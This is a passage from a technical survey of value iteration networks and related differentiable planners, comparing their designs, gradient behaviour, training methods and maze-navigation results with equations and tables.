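The inner expression equals $p_i v_j + (1-p_i) r_i$, a weighted average of the neighbour's value and the cell's own reward. In the five-cell corridor, let $r$ be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and let $p$ be 0.9. The values then settle at 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If cell 3 is a wall with $p = 0$, the values of cells 1, 2 and 3 stay at 0. The wall blocks the goal's value without a penalty, so the size of the map doesn't matter.

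The formula also removes one of the VIN's training problems. Each update either copies an earlier value or multiplies it by a factor of at most 1, so the values stay between 0 and 1, and an early value's effect on a later one cannot exceed 1. However, the signal can still vanish. If an untrained network sets $p$ to 0.5 everywhere, the goal's effect ten moves away is only about 0.001, so it helps to start training with nearby goals, as Nardelli and colleagues did.

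They trained all the planners by reinforcement learning. The agent had eight moves, and hitting a wall ended the episode. In their own maps, 30% of the cells were blocked. The 16×16 maps come from the dataset of Tamar and colleagues. The table gives the success rates over five runs, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Map size | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 63.6% ± 13.2 | 94.4% ± 5.6 | 100% |
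| 32×32 | 15.6% ± 5.3 | 68.8% ± 27.2 | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0% ± 4.1 | 53.2% ± 31.8 | 100% |

VProp did far better than the VIN, but its results on large maps varied widely from run to run. MVProp succeeded every time and took a shortest path. Unlike VProp, MVProp cannot represent negative rewards, and this restriction rules out the solution that fails on larger maps.

The VIN's poor results may have causes other than its fixed kernel. VProp and MVProp have the effects of the moves built in, while the VIN has to learn them from rare rewards. This VIN also did worse than the one Tamar and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, which reached 82.5% on 16×16 maps with four moves.

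In a second set of experiments, the obstacles moved. Some wandered at random, some fell down the map, and in one version up to six enemies chased the agent. Nardelli and colleagues trained on 8×8 maps and tested on maps of up to 32×32, where MVProp won clearly more often than the VIN. MVProp's update assumes deterministic moves and a static map, so it had to replan at every step. At best, the network that reads the map could learn to mark the cells near an enemy as hard to pass.

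MVProp also learned to steer a unit past lethal enemies in small scenarios from the video game StarCraft. It reached the goal in most random scenarios, and did about as well from raw pixels after longer training. The VIN did poorly whether or not its input was raw pixels.

### CALVIN: learning which moves are available

A single propagation factor per cell cannot block one direction and leave the others open. The planner of Ishida and Henriques, called CALVIN, can do this because it learns a separate availability for each action in each cell. It keeps a shared kernel $\hat P(\delta|a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ moves the agent by an offset $\delta$. A second quantity, $\hat A(s,a)$, is close to 1 if the action is possible in state $s$ and close to 0 if it is not. The score of an action is

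$$Q(s,a) = \big(1-\hat A(s,a)\big)\,\hat R_F + \hat A(s,a) \sum_{\delta} \hat P(\delta|a)\,\big( \hat R(a,\delta) + \gamma V(s+\delta) \big).$$

Here $\hat R(a,\delta)$ is the reward for a successful move, and $\hat R_F$ is a learned reward for attempting an impossible one. An impossible action scores $\hat R_F$, no matter how valuable the cell behind the wall is. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.6, going through the wall would score −0.6 instead of 0.3, so a detour of any length would be better. The agent also has a "done" action, which it must take at the target and which has no $\gamma V$ term.

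On a 15×15 map with nine actions (eight moves and "done"), CALVIN predicts about 2,000 availabilities, far fewer than the Hyper-VIN's 1.2 million kernel weights. When Ishida and Henriques repeated their wall test with CALVIN, 1.6% of cells failed, compared with 24.6% for the VIN.

However, the improvement also depends on additional losses. In principle, CALVIN could learn the availabilities through the planner, but Ishida and Henriques found that it needed these losses in practice. One trains the shared kernel to predict the movements in the expert's routes, and another trains the scores behind the availabilities to predict the expert's actions directly. These losses use the same data as a VIN, but they give the transition model a training signal that doesn't have to pass through the planning steps.

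Ishida and Henriques tested the planners on 15×15 mazes in three settings. In the first, the agent saw the whole maze. In the second, it saw only up to two cells away. In the third, it had a heading and could only turn or move forwards or backwards. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate over three seeds. The last column gives results for a loss that puts more weight on steps near the target.

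| | VIN | GPPN | CALVIN | CALVIN, reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze visible | 75.6% ± 20.6 | 91.3% ± 8.1 | 99.0% ± 1.0 | 99.7% ± 0.5 |
| Limited view | 3.6% ± 0.6 | 8.5% ± 3.5 | 48.0% ± 5.2 | 92.2% ± 1.3 |
| With heading | 11.0% ± 1.0 | 14.5% ± 2.1 | 90.0% ± 7.9 | 93.7% ± 6.2 |

When the agent's view was limited, about 90% of the training data showed it exploring before it had seen the target. Reweighting the loss almost doubled CALVIN's success rate in this setting. The VIN and the GPPN stayed below 12% with either loss, so both a better planner and better-balanced data were necessary.

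CALVIN's advantage was smaller with camera images. In simulated 3D mazes, it succeeded in 69.2% of runs on the larger maps, compared with 41.2% for the VIN and 33.3% for the GPPN. Ishida and Henriques then used the Active Vision Dataset, which contains more than 30,000 images taken by a robot in 19 indoor environments. The task was to find a soda bottle.

| | VIN | GPPN | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
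| Environments used in training | 61.6% ± 4.5 | 50.6% ± 9.2 | 70.3% ± 4.9 |
| New environments | 45.0% ± 1.0 | 44.0% ± 3.5 | 47.6% ± 6.0 |

In new environments, the differences are too small to show that CALVIN is better. Ishida and Henriques attribute this to the small dataset, whose validation set covers only three indoor scenes. Difficulty recognising the bottle and mapping an unfamiliar room from images may also have limited all three planners more than the transition model did.

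### Irregular graphs and moves that change with place

On a road network, the number of moves differs from junction to junction, so a kernel with fixed positions doesn't fit. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Value Iteration Networks*, replaced it with a matrix whose entries are

$$P_{ij} = A_{ij}\, K(X_i, X_j).$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, or zero if there is no edge. The learned function $K$ depends only on the relative positions of the two nodes, so moves still work the same way everywhere, but the graph determines which moves are possible. Unlike the Hyper-VIN or CALVIN, this network takes the possible moves as part of its input. On a regular grid, it reduces to an ordinary VIN.

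On new irregular graphs with 100 nodes, the generalised network reached the goal in 97.3% of runs, compared with 10.3% for a VIN, which was at a severe disadvantage because it received the graph as an image. Of two versions trained on graphs of only ten nodes, the one trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on all the 100-node graphs, while the one trained by imitation succeeded on 6.7%. The reinforcement learning version also completed all 1,000 test routes on each of two real road maps, Minnesota (2,642 junctions) and New York City (5,069 junctions). Its agent could only move along roads, so these tests did not involve avoiding obstacles.

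Part of this success came from updating the weights only at the end of each episode. Niu and colleagues found that the frequent updates in ordinary Q-learning kept changing the plan, and the policy never settled. Updating once per episode also improved the training of ordinary VINs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Value Iteration Networks*, considered a case that wall penalties cannot handle, where the same action has different effects in different open cells. They call an MDP spatially invariant if there is a function $d$ such that any two pairs of states with the same $d(s,s')$ also have the same transition probabilities. Every finite MDP meets this definition as written, because $d$ could give each pair its own value. The definition excludes some MDPs if $d$ is the difference between the two cells' coordinates, as in a VIN.

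Zhang and colleagues' Universal VIN estimates a separate list of possible next states for each state and action by counting transitions in the data. It groups similar probabilities and adjusts the shared values by backpropagation. They tested it on three kinds of 16×16 maps. In the regular maps, actions work normally. In the chessboard maps, each action has opposite effects on white and grey cells. In the "Mars" maps, an action's effect varies from cell to cell, as if the agent followed a compass in an irregular magnetic field. The table gives the success rates.

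| | Regular | Chessboard | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 99.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| GPPN | 94.0% | 95.2% | 25.3% |
| Universal VIN | 99.0% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Exact value iteration | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.3% |

The VIN nearly matched exact value iteration on the regular maps, which confirms that penalties can be enough when walls are the only irregularity and the map size is fixed. Zhang and colleagues attribute its failure on the chessboard to the kernel, but the output layer may be just as important. Every neighbour is still reachable from both colours, so a fixed kernel can in principle compute the right values. However, the output layer uses the same weights in every cell to choose an action from these values, while the correct action depends on the cell's colour. The VIN chose the right action 46.6% of the time on the chessboard, about half its 95.1% on regular maps, which is consistent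 with it having learned the actions for only one colour.

The Universal VIN's transitions belong to particular cells, so unlike MVProp, it cannot move to a larger map. Its transitions are also the same for every maze, so the reward map has to represent the walls that differ between mazes, as in the original VIN.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the Universal VIN to crafting tasks based on Minecraft, where each state is a collection of items. With imitation learning, it solved all the deterministic tasks, while the GPPN solved 51% and the VIN solved none. To run the GPPN and the VIN, the researchers had to arrange the collections on a grid. Neighbouring cells might not be one crafting step apart, so a small convolution kernel was unlikely to capture the right connections.

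## Training networks hundreds or thousands of updates deep

With kernels of width 3, a goal 1,000 moves away can influence the agent's first move only after about 1,000 updates. Lee and colleagues had gone up to 56 updates. In 2024, two overlapping teams led by Yuhui Wang published much deeper planners: Highway VIN, with up to 300 updates, and the Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN), with up to 5,000.

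### Shortening the route instead

A planner can also use fewer updates if its kernels are larger. With kernels of width 11, 200 updates could cover 1,000 moves. Wang and colleagues mention two VIN variants that use larger kernels, VIRN to plan in fewer iterations and GS-VIN to stabilise training. But large kernels suit mazes poorly, because a cell five columns away may be 50 moves away if there is a wall in between, and a fixed kernel applies the same weights whether or not the wall is there.

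Planning on a coarser map also shortens the route. The hierarchical VIN of Tamar and colleagues uses one coarse copy of the map, and the 2019 abstraction VIN uses several levels of abstraction. If each coarse cell covers a 4×4 block, a 1,000-move route shrinks to roughly 250 coarse moves. This loses little on open terrain. Depth is hardest to avoid in mazes with thin walls, because one coarse cell can contain two corridors that don't connect, and the coarse plan may go through the wall between them.

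### How the VIN collapses

In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang and colleagues trained planners of many depths, each with three random seeds. They followed Lee and colleagues' setup, with kernels of width 5 and the Differential Drive rule, under which turns count towards path length.

One baseline was a VIN with plain skip connections. It divides the updates into blocks, and each block outputs a weighted average of the value maps from all its updates. The table gives success rates on 15×15 mazes, where "short" paths have up to 30 moves and "long" ones 60 to 100.

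| Updates | VIN, short | VIN, long | Skip connections, short | Skip connections, long | GPPN, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99.8% | 76.2% | 99.7% | 75.9% | 65.2% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 99.7% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| 80 | 0.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 62.2% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0% | 99.4% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 50.9% |

The VIN solved nearly every short task with 60 updates but almost none with 80. On 25×25 mazes, its success rate on paths of up to 60 moves fell from 96.5% with 60 updates to 0.2% with 90. The mazes themselves were manageable, since networks with fewer updates could solve them.

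The collapsed networks probably produced output that no longer depended on the maze. On 25×25 mazes, the VIN scored 0.24% on the shorter paths at 180, 240 and 300 updates, with no variation between seeds. The skip-connection network got the same score at 300 updates. Different architectures with different seeds are unlikely to agree that closely unless they all output the same fixed move. Such a move would still solve a few trivial tasks.

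Skip connections delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the baseline with skip connections fails at 200 updates on 15×15 mazes and at 180 on 25×25 mazes, although they write that it keeps its performance at greater depths. Its long-range planning got worse well before that. On 25×25 mazes, its success rate on paths of 130 to 230 moves fell from 17.5% with 60 updates to 0.4% with 150.

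The GPPN solved more than 99.9% of the short 15×15 tasks at every depth, so its gates kept it trainable. But it never solved more than 2.8% of the tasks with the longest paths in 25×25 mazes, and with 300 updates it solved 0.02%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a black-box update with little bias towards planning tends to learn patterns that suit short routes. The training data may encourage this, because the tasks start from every reachable cell and most of those cells are close to the goal. The data can't be the whole explanation, since Highway VIN learned to solve long paths from the same kind of mazes.

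### Highway VIN's three additions

Highway VIN groups its updates into blocks. Each block starts with an ordinary VIN update, which turns the incoming value map into a new map $V_1$. The remaining updates in the block use an exploration module, which replaces the maximum with a random choice. In each cell, it picks a latent action at random and passes on that action's score. With $U_1 = V_1$ and $U_b$ for the map after the $b$-th update, a block of $B$ updates outputs

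$$V_{\text{out}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} A_b \max\big(U_b,\, V_1\big), \qquad A_b = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha \max(U_b, V_1)\big)}{\sum_{c=1}^{B} \exp\big(\alpha \max(U_c, V_1)\big)}$$

separately for each cell. The maximum is the filter gate, which throws away any explored value lower than the one from the ordinary update. The weights $A_b$ form the aggregate gate, which averages what remains and favours higher values. Each block learns its own $\alpha$, which sets how strongly it favours them.

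In the same five-cell corridor, with all values starting at 0, the ordinary update gives cell 4 a value of 1. Suppose the exploration module then happens to pick "right" in cell 3 and "left" in cell 4. Cell 3 gets 0.9, an improvement. Cell 4 gets 0, because cell 3's value was still 0 before this update, and the filter gate restores it to 1. The aggregate gate then takes a weighted average of cell 3's two values, 0 and 0.9, which is 0.45 with $\alpha = 0$ and 0.89 with $\alpha = 5$.

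The design comes from highway value iteration, an algorithm that converges to the optimal values whatever actions it follows in its exploration steps, as long as it includes the filter gate. When the values start below the optimum, following arbitrary actions can't push them above it, and the filter gate keeps the result from falling below that of an ordinary update. A block therefore makes at least as much progress as one step of value iteration. However, the guarantee assumes a proper MDP with discounting, and Highway VIN's kernel weights, like the VIN's, aren't constrained to represent one.

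The aggregate gate also shortens the route gradients travel. Since $V_1$ feeds directly into each block's output, a gradient can cross the block through a single ordinary update. The 300-update network has 30 blocks, so its shortest gradient route passes through 30 updates, a depth at which plain VINs train well. But short routes can't be sufficient, because the skip-connection baseline has equally short ones and still collapsed.

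### What the exploration module contributes

During training, the exploration module passes gradients through actions that the maximum would not have selected and that would otherwise have received almost no correction. After training, Wang and colleagues switch off the random choice, so every exploration module takes the maximum, as an ordinary update does.

In one ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced the exploration modules with ordinary updates from the start, and success fell notably on 25×25 mazes. Because the two networks have the same architecture once trained and can represent the same functions, the modules' random choices must have helped gradient descent find better weights. The researchers compare the technique to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to make it more robust.

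Removing the filter gate also reduced success considerably, as the theory predicts, because random actions can then lower the values. Adding more exploration modules in parallel had mixed effects, with three modules working best at 100 updates and one at 300.

Wang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the selected latent actions, which is zero if the network selects the same action everywhere and rises as it uses the available actions more evenly.

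| | 40 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN, 15×15 mazes | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Highway VIN, 15×15 mazes | 2.04 | 3.53 | 4.17 |

"Highway Value Iteration Networks" takes the difference in entropy as a sign that diverse actions help information flow through the network. The entropy measurements are weaker evidence for this than the ablation. The VIN had already collapsed at 100 and 200 updates, so its low entropy may be a symptom of the failure. If entropy was measured during training, Highway VIN's high entropy is close to what random choice alone would produce. The number of blocks stayed at 20, so exploration modules made up half of the updates at depth 40 and nine tenths at depth 200, and entropy rose with their share.

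### Highway VIN's results

The table gives each network's success rate on the longest paths at its best depth. The ViZDoom mazes were 15×15 cells.

| | VIN | Skip connections | GPPN | Highway VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15, 60–100 moves | 76.2% | 75.9% | 67.0% | 98.6% |
| 25×25, 130–230 moves | 7.9% | 17.5% | 2.8% | 90.1% |
| ViZDoom, 60–100 moves | 69.4% | 63.8% | 44.4% | 97.0% |

Highway VIN was the only one of the four that benefited much from extra depth. On the longest paths in 25×25 grids, its success rate rose from 20.7% with 60 updates to 61.1% with 120 and 90.1% with 300.

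Its routes were often longer than necessary. With 300 updates, it reached the goal in 92.3% of 25×25 tasks with paths of 60 to 130 moves, but took a shortest path in only 73.4%. Evidently, its values were accurate enough to lead the agent to the goal but not to rank similar routes.

The additions add at most two weights per block, but they need a fair amount of memory. With 300 updates, Highway VIN used 15 GB of graphics card memory, compared with 3.1 GB for the VIN and 103 GB for the GPPN. Training took 9 hours, versus 7.5 for the VIN.

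### DT-VIN: a small kernel for every cell

Highway VIN still uses one kernel for every cell of every maze. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang and colleagues changed that and dropped the exploration modules and gates. DT-VIN's update is

$$\bar V^{(k)}(i,j) = \max_a \sum_{p,q} T^{(i,j)}_{a,p,q}\, \Big( \bar R(i+p,\,j+q) + \bar V^{(k-1)}(i+p,\,j+q) \Big),$$

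where the superscript means that the weights $T$ depend on the cell. A single convolutional layer reads the 3×3 patch around each cell and outputs a score for each of the nine positions in the kernel, separately for four latent actions. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

This layer has only $4 \times 3^4 = 324$ weights, compared with 36 in a fixed kernel of the same shape, yet it produces 360,000 kernel weights for a 100×100 maze. It is also expressive enough to bring the planner very close to exact value iteration without discounting. For the latent action "right", the layer could give the cell on the right a score of 10 if it is open and −10 if it is a wall, the agent's own cell a score of 0, and all other cells −10. After the softmax, an open cell on the right gets a weight of 0.99995. If that cell is a wall, the agent's own cell gets 0.9996, so the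 agent stays put. One layer can compute these scores because whether a neighbour is open is a linear function of the patch.

### Why a softmax kernel prevents explosions

In DT-VIN, the entries of the Jacobians that carry gradients back through the updates are never negative, and each row adds up to 1, or less at the edge of the map. The size of the signal going back one update therefore satisfies

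$$\sum_j \big|g^{(k-1)}_j\big| \;\le\; \sum_i \big|g^{(k)}_i\big| \sum_j J^{(k)}_{ij} \;\le\; \sum_i \big|g^{(k)}_i\big|.$$

The total cannot grow, no matter how many updates the network has. Growth in the value maps is also limited, because each update can raise the largest value by at most the largest reward.

The gradient for the kernel weights still grows with depth because it sums contributions from all updates. In the worst case, it grows with the square of the depth, by a factor of about 180,000 for 600 updates. By comparison, a VIN with weights of 1.1 could multiply a signal by about $7 \times 10^{24}$ over the same number of updates.

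The softmax also makes it much easier to keep a weight close to 1. If one neighbour's score is 10 above the other eight, its weight is 0.9996, and about half of a signal remains after 1,800 updates. Raising the score further moves the weight closer to 1 but cannot push it past 1. In a plain VIN the weight can exceed 1, so training would have to keep it from being either too low or too high.

Gradients can still vanish before they reach the early updates. Choosing a move depends on differences between neighbouring values, so the loss produces both positive and negative gradients. An untrained kernel spreads its weight over all nine cells, and hundreds of rounds of this averaging will mostly cancel them out. The early updates therefore need training signals that start closer to them.

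### The adaptive highway loss

DT-VIN gets those signals by grading its intermediate value maps. For each training task, Wang and colleagues take the length $l$ of the shortest path and apply the loss to the output of every tenth update from $l$ onwards:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{(x,y,l)} \;\; \sum_{\substack{l \le n \le N \\ n \bmod 10 = 0}} \ell\Big(f\big(\bar V^{(n)}(x)\big),\, y\Big).$$

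Here $x$ is the maze with its start and goal, $y$ is the correct move, $f$ is the output layer, $N$ is the total number of updates, and $Z$ is the number of terms in the sum. In a 600-update network, a task with a 35-move path contributes losses at updates 40, 50 and so on up to 600. Wang and colleagues keep applying losses after update 40 because the network isn't given the path length when it is used, so the final map has to be right for short tasks as well. After training, only the last update's output is used, and the planner stays the same.

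The restriction $n \ge l$ matters because information about a goal 35 moves away hasn't reached the agent's cell after 20 updates. Training the network to output the correct move at that point would reward guessing from local features, similar to the shortcut that Ye and colleagues found in transformers.

In a 1,800-move task, the gradient still has to pass back through 1,800 updates to reach the goal's reward. Training on nearby goals helps indirectly, because every cell uses the same 324 weights. Once the network has learned from nearby goals how walls and open cells affect a move, it has also learned what it needs for distant ones.

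### Results on 35×35 and 100×100 mazes

The agent could move in four directions, and each network was trained with three random seeds. The table gives the success rates from the 2024 version of the paper, at the best depth for each network. For DT-VIN, the best depth was 600 updates on the smaller mazes and 5,000 on the larger ones.

| Maze and path length | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
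| 35×35, 1–100 moves | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100% |
| 35×35, 100–200 moves | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 99.99% |
| 35×35, 200–300 moves | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100×100, 1–600 moves | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
| 100×100, 600–1,200 moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.65% |

Unlike Highway VIN, DT-VIN took a shortest path almost every time it reached the goal. It also did best on 35×35 ViZDoom mazes at every path length.

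The zeros in the last row are partly due to limited depth. All three baselines did best with 600 updates on the 100×100 mazes, and 600 updates with kernels of width 5 can carry information at most 1,200 cells. The GPPN ran out of graphics card memory at greater depths. Wang and colleagues trained the VIN and Highway VIN with 5,000 updates, but neither benefited. The 35×35 results are a fairer comparison because every network could use 600 updates there, twice the length of the longest path.

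On 15×15 mazes, the VIN's success rate here fell to zero for paths longer than 30 moves, whereas in the Highway VIN experiments it solved up to 76.2% of tasks with paths of 60 to 100 moves. Different movement rules probably explain much of this gap. A 60-move path covers fewer cells when turns count as moves, and Lee and colleagues had already found that VINs trained unusually well under Differential Drive. Path lengths and success rates from the two sets of experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

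### The four ablations

Wang and colleagues tested each part of DT-VIN on 35×35 mazes with 600 updates.

Without the softmax, the network failed on every task because the gradients exploded and the weights overflowed. This is direct evidence for the gradient explosion that Lee and colleagues had only suspected in VINs, although it comes from a much deeper network with a different kernel.

Removing the highway loss reduced performance, but the network still learned. Applying the loss to every update, regardless of path length, hurt performance more than removing it did, as one would expect if applying the loss to early updates encourages guessing.

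When Wang and colleagues restored the fixed kernel, success dropped sharply. This network still used the highway loss, which they say is harmful when the latent MDP is too limited to represent the maze. The comparison may therefore overstate how much the fixed kernel alone reduces success.

Depth mattered mainly for long paths. On paths of 200 moves, networks with 300 updates did much better than those with 100, and on paths of 300 moves, networks with 600 updates did much better than those with 300. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because 100 updates can't cover 200 moves.

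### What changed since the Hyper-VIN

The Hyper-VIN also predicted a kernel for every cell, yet it trained badly with only 20 updates. Both designs can represent something very close to exact value iteration in a maze, so expressivity doesn't explain why only one of them trained well.

But DT-VIN's function class is much smaller. On a 15×15 maze, it predicts 8,100 kernel weights, compared with the Hyper-VIN's 1.2 million. It has only four latent actions, the same as the number of real moves, and uses the same transitions for rewards and values. Its weights must be probabilities, and each kernel depends only on the cells next to it. These restrictions rule out many latent MDPs that no maze requires, while keeping the correct one.

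It is less clear which restriction matters most, because no experiment changed one design into the other a step at a time. The softmax ablation used 600 updates, where exploding gradients are a far greater danger than at 20, so it doesn't establish that a softmax would have fixed the Hyper-VIN. The Capability Iteration Network of Nie and colleagues had similar restrictions and trained steadily without any highway loss, which is some independent evidence that the restrictions help as a group.

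### Costs and remaining limits

The highway loss needs the shortest path length for every training task. In imitation learning, the expert's route provides this length, but an agent learning from rewards isn't given it. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating it during training. The designer also has to choose a depth at least as great as the longest path the network will need to plan, and the agent has to compute all of those updates even when the goal is nearby.

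With 600 updates on 35×35 mazes, the networks had the following costs on Nvidia A100 graphics cards:

| | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4.2 GB | 182 GB | 41.3 GB | 53.3 GB |
| Training time | 8.4 hours | 4.2 hours | 14.3 hours | 12.1 hours |

DT-VIN needed almost 13 times as much memory as the VIN. If memory grows in proportion to both the number of cells and the number of updates, the same batch of 100×100 mazes with 5,000 updates would take about 3,600 GB. Training at that scale would need smaller batches, many GPUs or recomputing values during the backward pass.

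The 2024 experiments covered only mazes. The version published in 2025 adds continuous control and lunar rover navigation, and Wang and colleagues report that DT-VIN outperformed existing methods on those tasks too. Continuous control is the harder of the two additions for this kind of design, because a patch of nine cells describes how a body moves less accurately than it describes how walls block a corridor.

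In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Javali and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to reach goals, in a field where two to five layers had been typical. The layers did not have to correspond to steps of value iteration, but greater depth still improved performance significantly. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) introduced a value iteration network that addresses partial observability instead of depth, by favouring reducing uncertainty before pursuing the reward.

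DT-VIN uses much of its memory to store the results of each update for the backward pass, so its memory use grows with depth. *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* avoids this growth by computing gradients from the Bellman equation that the final values satisfy.

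## Differentiating at the fixed point instead of through every update

Implicit differentiation uses only the final values, instead of backpropagating through every update as unrolled differentiation does. If the updates have converged, those values satisfy $v^* = f(v^*, \theta)$, where $f$ is a single update and $\theta$ denotes the weights. This equation determines how $v^*$ responds to a small change in the weights, regardless of the steps that produced $v^*$.

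### The gradient of a fixed point

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{dv^*}{d\theta} = J\,\frac{dv^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta},$$

$$(I - J)\,\frac{dv^*}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta},$$

$$\frac{dv^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of one update at $v^*$. The first line requires $v^*$ to be differentiable, which the implicit function theorem guarantees under certain conditions.

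For a 49×49 map, $I - J$ has about 5.8 million entries, and every map has its own matrix. Fortunately, training doesn't need the inverse itself. It only needs the product of the inverse with $g$, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to $v^*$. This product, $z$, satisfies

$$z = J^\top z + g, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = z^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

The backward pass therefore solves a second, linear fixed-point problem. Repeating the update from $z = 0$ gives $g$, then $g + J^\top g$, and so on. Each repetition adds what backpropagation through one more update would add, except that $J$ always comes from the final values, so the network can discard all the earlier ones.

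In a one-state example, the only action returns the agent to the same state with a reward of 1, and the value weight is $\theta = 0.9$. The update is $f(v) = 1 + \theta v$, so the value settles at $v^* = 10$. At this fixed point, $J = 0.9$ and $\partial f/\partial\theta = v^* = 10$, so the gradient is $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. The table compares this with unrolled differentiation, starting from $v = 0$.

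| Forward updates | Value | Gradient through every update | Gradient from the fixed-point formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 26.4 | 65.1 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The two methods agree once the values have converged. After ten updates, the formula gives 65.1, which matches neither the gradient of the ten-update network nor the gradient of the fixed point.

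The backward pass can also stop too early. With $g = 1$, plain repetition gives $z = 1$, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, but it reaches only 7.9 after 15 repetitions. Anderson acceleration, a standard solver, extrapolates from earlier guesses. Here, an update raises a guess of 0 by 1 and a guess of 1 by 0.9. The change shrinks by 0.1 each time the guess increases by 1, so it should reach zero at 10, which is the exact answer.

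Implicit differentiation doesn't strengthen distant signals. As in the planner of Gehring and colleagues, the inverse $(I - J)^{-1}$ equals $I + J + J^2 + \cdots$, so the effect of a reward 101 moves away still contains a product of 100 weights.

### When the formula holds

Differentiating at the fixed point requires that the forward pass reach one, that $I - J$ be invertible, and that $f$ be smooth nearby. *DEFlow* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that uses such fixed points, adds that applying $f$ repeatedly converges at a steady rate if $f$ is a contraction, which always brings two different inputs closer together.

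Exact value iteration with discounting is a contraction, but a VIN with unconstrained weights may not be. In the one-state example, a weight of 1 makes $I - J$ zero, and there is no fixed point because every update adds 1 to the value. A weight of 1.1 gives a fixed point at −10, but if the value starts at zero, repeated updates increase it without limit.

The softmax kernels of DT-VIN don't guarantee a usable fixed point either. Their weights add up to 1 and there is no discounting, so the values rise forever if the agent can keep collecting a positive reward. If the agent can wait at the goal without penalty, the values may settle, but $I - J$ is singular or close to it. Implicit differentiation would probably need some discounting, which weakens distant signals.

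The maximum over actions is not smooth where two actions tie. Away from ties, a small change in the weights doesn't change the best action in any state, so the formula is exact. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) derives this for the Bellman equation when each state has a single best action. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026) applies the same rule, holding the best action fixed and differentiating the rest. The theorem doesn't cover ties, which are common in open mazes because several routes are often equally short.

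Differentiating at the fixed point also reduces the gradient signal to losing actions. In an unrolled VIN, an action that wins only in the early updates still receives a gradient from them, whereas at the fixed point only the final winners contribute to $J$.

### Deep equilibrium models

In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) made implicit differentiation practical for large networks. They had observed that language models that repeat a single layer tend to settle into a steady state as depth increases. Instead of applying a fixed number of layers, a deep equilibrium model finds this state with a general equation solver and computes the gradient with the formula above. Recurrent backpropagation, an older method for training recurrent networks, uses the same idea.

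On a text collection of more than 100 million words, the change cut the memory of a 70-layer convolutional model from 24.7 GB to 3.3 GB, with slightly better predictions. The usual way to save memory, recomputing some values during the backward pass instead of storing them, cut it to 5.2 GB. However, the equilibrium model took 2.4 times as long to train and 1.6 times as long to run as the 70-layer model.

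Bai and colleagues note that the repeated layer generally has to be "stable and constrained". Gates in their convolutional model and normalisation in their transformer limited the size of the outputs. A VIN has neither gates nor normalisation. Even with these limits, the solver needed more iterations as training went on, possibly because training enlarged the Jacobian. Accuracy fell quickly when the solver stopped too far from the equilibrium.

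Deep equilibrium models are not normally guaranteed to converge. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato (2026) restructured an image classifier so that its forward and backward passes provably converge, which made it up to 4.75 times faster but slightly less accurate. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that ordinary networks with repeated layers could classify images more accurately and in less computing time than equilibrium models. Planning is a more promising use because it needs many more updates, so memory becomes the obstacle. *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (2024) applied the equilibrium approach to networks that imitate classical algorithms, partly because it allows updates that contain a maximum.

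### SymVIN and ConvGPPN

In *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, Zhao, Xu and Wong used this method to train a VIN, a symmetric VIN (SymVIN) and a convolutional version of the GPPN (ConvGPPN). The implicit versions have the prefix "ID".

*Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SymVIN. If a map turns by 90 degrees, its shortest paths turn with it. An ordinary VIN has to learn this from examples, because its kernels for moving north and west are unrelated. SymVIN uses steerable convolutions, whose kernels are tied together so that rotating or reflecting the input rotates or reflects the output in the same way.

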